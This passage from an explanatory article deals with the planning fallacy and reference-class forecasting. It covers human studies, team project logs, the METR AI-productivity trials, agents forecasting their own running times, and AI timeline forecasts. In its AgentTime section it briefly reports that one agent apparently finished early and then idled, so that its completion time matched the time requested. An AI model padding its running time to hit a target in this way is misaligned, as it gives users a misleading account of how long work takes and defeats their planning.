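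People's memories of past projects also seem to depend on when they are asked. In Study 6, people who listed past projects after predicting remembered finishing 0.2 days earlier than they had expected, while those who listed them first remembered finishing 0.5 days later. Making a prediction may affect what people then remember, or people who know their memories are meant to improve a prediction may feel they should report some lateness. Friesdorf found no sign of substantial memory bias, because the lateness that the listing groups remembered mostly matched their bias on the new project. The control groups fit the memory-bias account better, because they remembered being slightly early and then finished the new project late.

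Friesdorf also accepts that participants may have guessed that the researchers wanted later predictions. The group that predicted twice was partly a check on this, but its task was much less elaborate than listing half a dozen projects. People can also make later predictions without consulting their past. In four experiments by Wiese and colleagues, people who planned a task backwards, from the last step to the first, predicted later finishes than people who planned forwards. In the one experiment that recorded actual finishing times, the backward planners' predictions were also less biased.

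Friesdorf's participants all had to build their reference class from memory in a few minutes during an online survey. Friesdorf proposes that future studies have people log their predictions and finishing times in a diary or an app, and draw the reference class from the log.

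## Forecasting AI projects and AI timelines from past times

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, discussed this research in the blog post *Planning Fallacy* (2007). Dozens of later posts on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, link to it. Yudkowsky calls the outside view a "fairly reliable way to fix the planning fallacy" for people whose project broadly resembles earlier ones. He advises them to ask how long the earlier projects took and accept the answer, ignoring whatever seems special about the new one.

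One of Yudkowsky's examples is a study in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which is also when they said they usually finished. The past was an excellent guide for these students but a poor one in the 1994 experiment, where students finished well before the dates their records implied. Yudkowsky doesn't mention that result, or that recalling the past had no effect until students had to apply it. He does avoid the second problem by advising people to use the past time as their forecast rather than just bear it in mind. But his method also discards the plan, which Kahneman and Tversky kept.

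Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people were using the term too broadly. He listed things he had heard people call the outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to expert surveys, and distrusting claims that sound like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He objected that people gave the other methods credibility based on evidence that wasn't about those methods.

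One of Kokotajlo's examples is the planning fallacy. Someone feels that things generally take longer than people expect, so they double their estimate of the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Kokotajlo allows this, but he wants the person to call it bias correction, admit that the factor of two is a guess, and look for data. A LessWrong reviewer replied that misuse is a weak reason to drop a useful term, which seems fair. Whatever people call the adjustment, they can't work out from an experiment on students' assignments how many years to add to an AGI forecast.

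### A team's own project

The closest match to the 1994 experiment is a team predicting when it will finish its own work. Suppose a team plans to build a new coding test for AI models in six weeks. According to its log, its last five projects took 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0 times as long as first planned. Multiplying six weeks by these ratios gives 6.6, 7.2, 8.4, 9.0 and 12.0 weeks, so the median forecast is 8.4 weeks and the range is 6.6 to 12 weeks.

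If the new project is like the others, its ratio is equally likely to have any rank among the six, from lowest to highest. The project therefore has a one in six chance of exceeding that range and taking more than 12 weeks. A team that wants to keep five promises out of six should promise 12 weeks rather than 8.4.

The ratios only work if the team made the new plan the same way as the old ones. If it has already padded the plan to allow for its usual delays, multiplying by the ratio counts those delays twice. Abandoned projects also have to stay in the log, even though they have no ratio. Leaving them out would repeat the mistake of reading Seymour Fox's figures as "seven to ten years" and ignoring the teams that never finished.

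The team can then ask the scenario question from the linking step: given how past projects went, what would make this one take 8.4 weeks? Perhaps a trial run exposes a bug in the scoring, and the people due to check the answers are busy with a paper. The team may also find a reason to adjust the number. If the project that took twice as long spent a month waiting for a data licence, and the new one needs no licence, the team may want to give the 2.0 less weight. The danger is that the team will explain away every past delay like this. Nobody has shown that writing the scenario makes forecasts more accurate.

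Keeping a log matters because people can misjudge their own speed even after the work is done. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. The tasks took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each one. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had in fact made them 19% slower, according to the times they had reported for each task.

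The developers were judging how much time AI had saved, which nobody can see by looking at a single task, so their error doesn't show that they misremembered how long the tasks took. But a developer needs to know the time saved to plan the next job. Suppose a job takes 10 hours without AI. Someone who believes in the 20% saving will allow 8 hours and, at the measured slowdown, need 11.9, so that belief alone produces an overrun ratio of about 1.5.

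The first trial tested the tools of early 2025, and AI has probably sped developers up since then. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers. It estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new ones, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR thinks the real savings were larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

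Hours also became harder to record because developers often worked on something unrelated while an AI agent finished its part. A team can avoid this problem by logging each project's start and finish dates, which it needs for a six-week plan anyway. But it can't avoid the risk that ratios from a year ago describe a way of working it has since abandoned.

People who publish forecasts miss their own dates too. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced a tentative plan to revise the group's AI forecasts every quarter. The second-quarter update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, came out on 16 August, nearly seven weeks after the quarter had ended. In it, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) attributed the delay to a rush to publish another scenario, a blog post on regulation and changes to their model. These reasons are probably true but specific to that quarter, like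 the reasons the late students gave in 1994. The next update followed within three months, so a single delay would have been a poor basis for a ratio.

### AI agents predicting their own running time

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. A user who wants to know when the work will be ready might ask the agent. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long they would take on 222 tasks, ranging from science questions to coding and automated research. In a separate session, each agent did the task with no time limit while a timer outside its workspace measured how long it took.

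| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Average bias | Typical miss | Typical miss with the bias removed (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3× too long | 3.8× | 2.6× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4× too long | 2.9× | 2.8× |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3× too long | 2.6× | 2.5× |

The last column estimates the effect of dividing all of an agent's forecasts by its average bias, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. This would help a good deal with Sol, whose forecasts are consistently too long, but barely with Astra or Fable, because most of their error varies from task to task. As with the students in 1994, removing the bias can leave forecasts about as inaccurate as before.

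Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that the agents' errors run in the opposite direction to people's. But unlike the students, these agents had no record of past times to disregard, because each forecast came from a new session and none of the study's conditions showed an agent its own past running times. The study did not test whether an agent would forecast better after seeing its record, or would need something like the linking step to use it.

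In a preliminary study, giving the agents more information about the task itself did not consistently reduce their forecasting errors. The agents predicted how long they would take to rebuild a program from scratch, in some cases after reading its documentation or exploring it in a test environment. With the extra information, Sol's forecasts became even longer, whereas a more detailed plan tends to make people's predictions more optimistic.

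Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, offers an explanation for the long forecasts. Language models learn from text how long tasks take people but have no access to their own speed, so in effect they use human work as the reference class. On 68 short tasks, GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times the real duration, and GPT-4o's were 3.6 times. But two small open models typically guessed too short, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the real duration, and their guesses had no reliable relation to it.

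The explanation also can't be that agents simply report how long a human would take. In another preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5 predicted that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as Fable 5 itself, and Sol predicted about three times as long as itself. Both models seem to allow for being faster than humans, but not enough.

A good record of past completion times should be easier to get for an agent than for a student, because the software that runs the agent can log every running time exactly. Nobody then has to rely on the agent's own estimate. Agents estimated fairly closely how long they had just taken when they could see the timestamps in their sessions, but without timestamps, Sol's typical estimate went from being off by a factor of 1.07 to being off by a factor of 5.4. The log may go out of date quickly, though, because running time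 also depends on the provider's hardware and changes with each new model.

A user could also ask the agent to work for exactly the forecast time. Astra finished 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time. But in 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish early and then went idle, and a forecast that comes true this way is no use for planning.

### Forecasting when advanced AI will arrive

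A timeline forecast predicts when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Nobody has yet built an AI that can replace the best human researchers, so there are no past completion times to average. Most forecasters also observe the work rather than plan it. In the fifth of the 1994 studies, observers predicted that students would finish later than they actually did, so there is no reason to assume that an observer's date is too early. The date also depends on whichever company gets there first, so every company could run late on its own plans and the fastest could still finish sooner than observers expected.

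Forecasters can still apply their own record on earlier milestones to new forecasts. *AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, April 2025) describes a possible path to superintelligence, with many dated predictions. Ten months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace, which corresponds to an overrun ratio of about 1.5.

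They then applied this to the rest of the scenario. AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would take:

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or about the end of 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or about the middle of 2029

Lifland and Kokotajlo pushed these dates even later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly. This is much like the linking step, since they worked out the date their record implied and then considered how the future might differ from the past.

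The 65% figure is uncertain because the forecasters graded themselves and the result depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and by July 2026 new data had also moved their main estimate to about 75%. The errors went in both directions. In mid-2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 74.5%, below the 85% the scenario predicted for then. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

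In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. In February, the forecasters had listed AI's contribution to software research as behind the scenario's pace. In August, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4%.

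We can now check the February correction. The scenario reaches this speed-up 24 months after publication, but it actually came after 19. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would have taken 24 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 37 months. The corrected forecast was too late by about a year and a half, while the original was too late by only five months. This is a single measure, based on an estimate that METR thought could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But it shows how badly a past error can mislead when the pace changes. An overrun ratio is useful as long as the causes of delay stay much the same. The 2025 ratio came from a period when people did most of the research, and it could not account for AI taking over a growing part of it.

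Kokotajlo's own forecasts show the same problem. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median date for AGI was 2027 in February 2024, 2028 a year later, and the end of 2029 by August 2025. Those delays could be read as the planning fallacy, but his forecasts later moved earlier. By April 2026, his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, he and his co-authors all predicted that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. These are different milestones, so the dates can't be compared directly, but the direction of the changes clearly reversed.

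For the November forecast, Lifland and colleagues mostly extrapolated recent trends instead of correcting for past errors. One extrapolation, based on researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, gives a date of mid-2028. The group warns that such reports may overstate the speed-up. METR's first trial supports this warning, since developers in it reported a speed-up when they had actually slowed down.

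Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Comparing this with 2027 exaggerates the disagreement, because automating all work is harder than automating AI research. But Erdil and Kokotajlo also differ on the same event: Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

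The planning fallacy can't show whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right, because neither is predicting when he will finish his own work. Much also depends on whether AI keeps accelerating AI research, a question that studying students' assignments can't answer. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027 will be easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, an online video game store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
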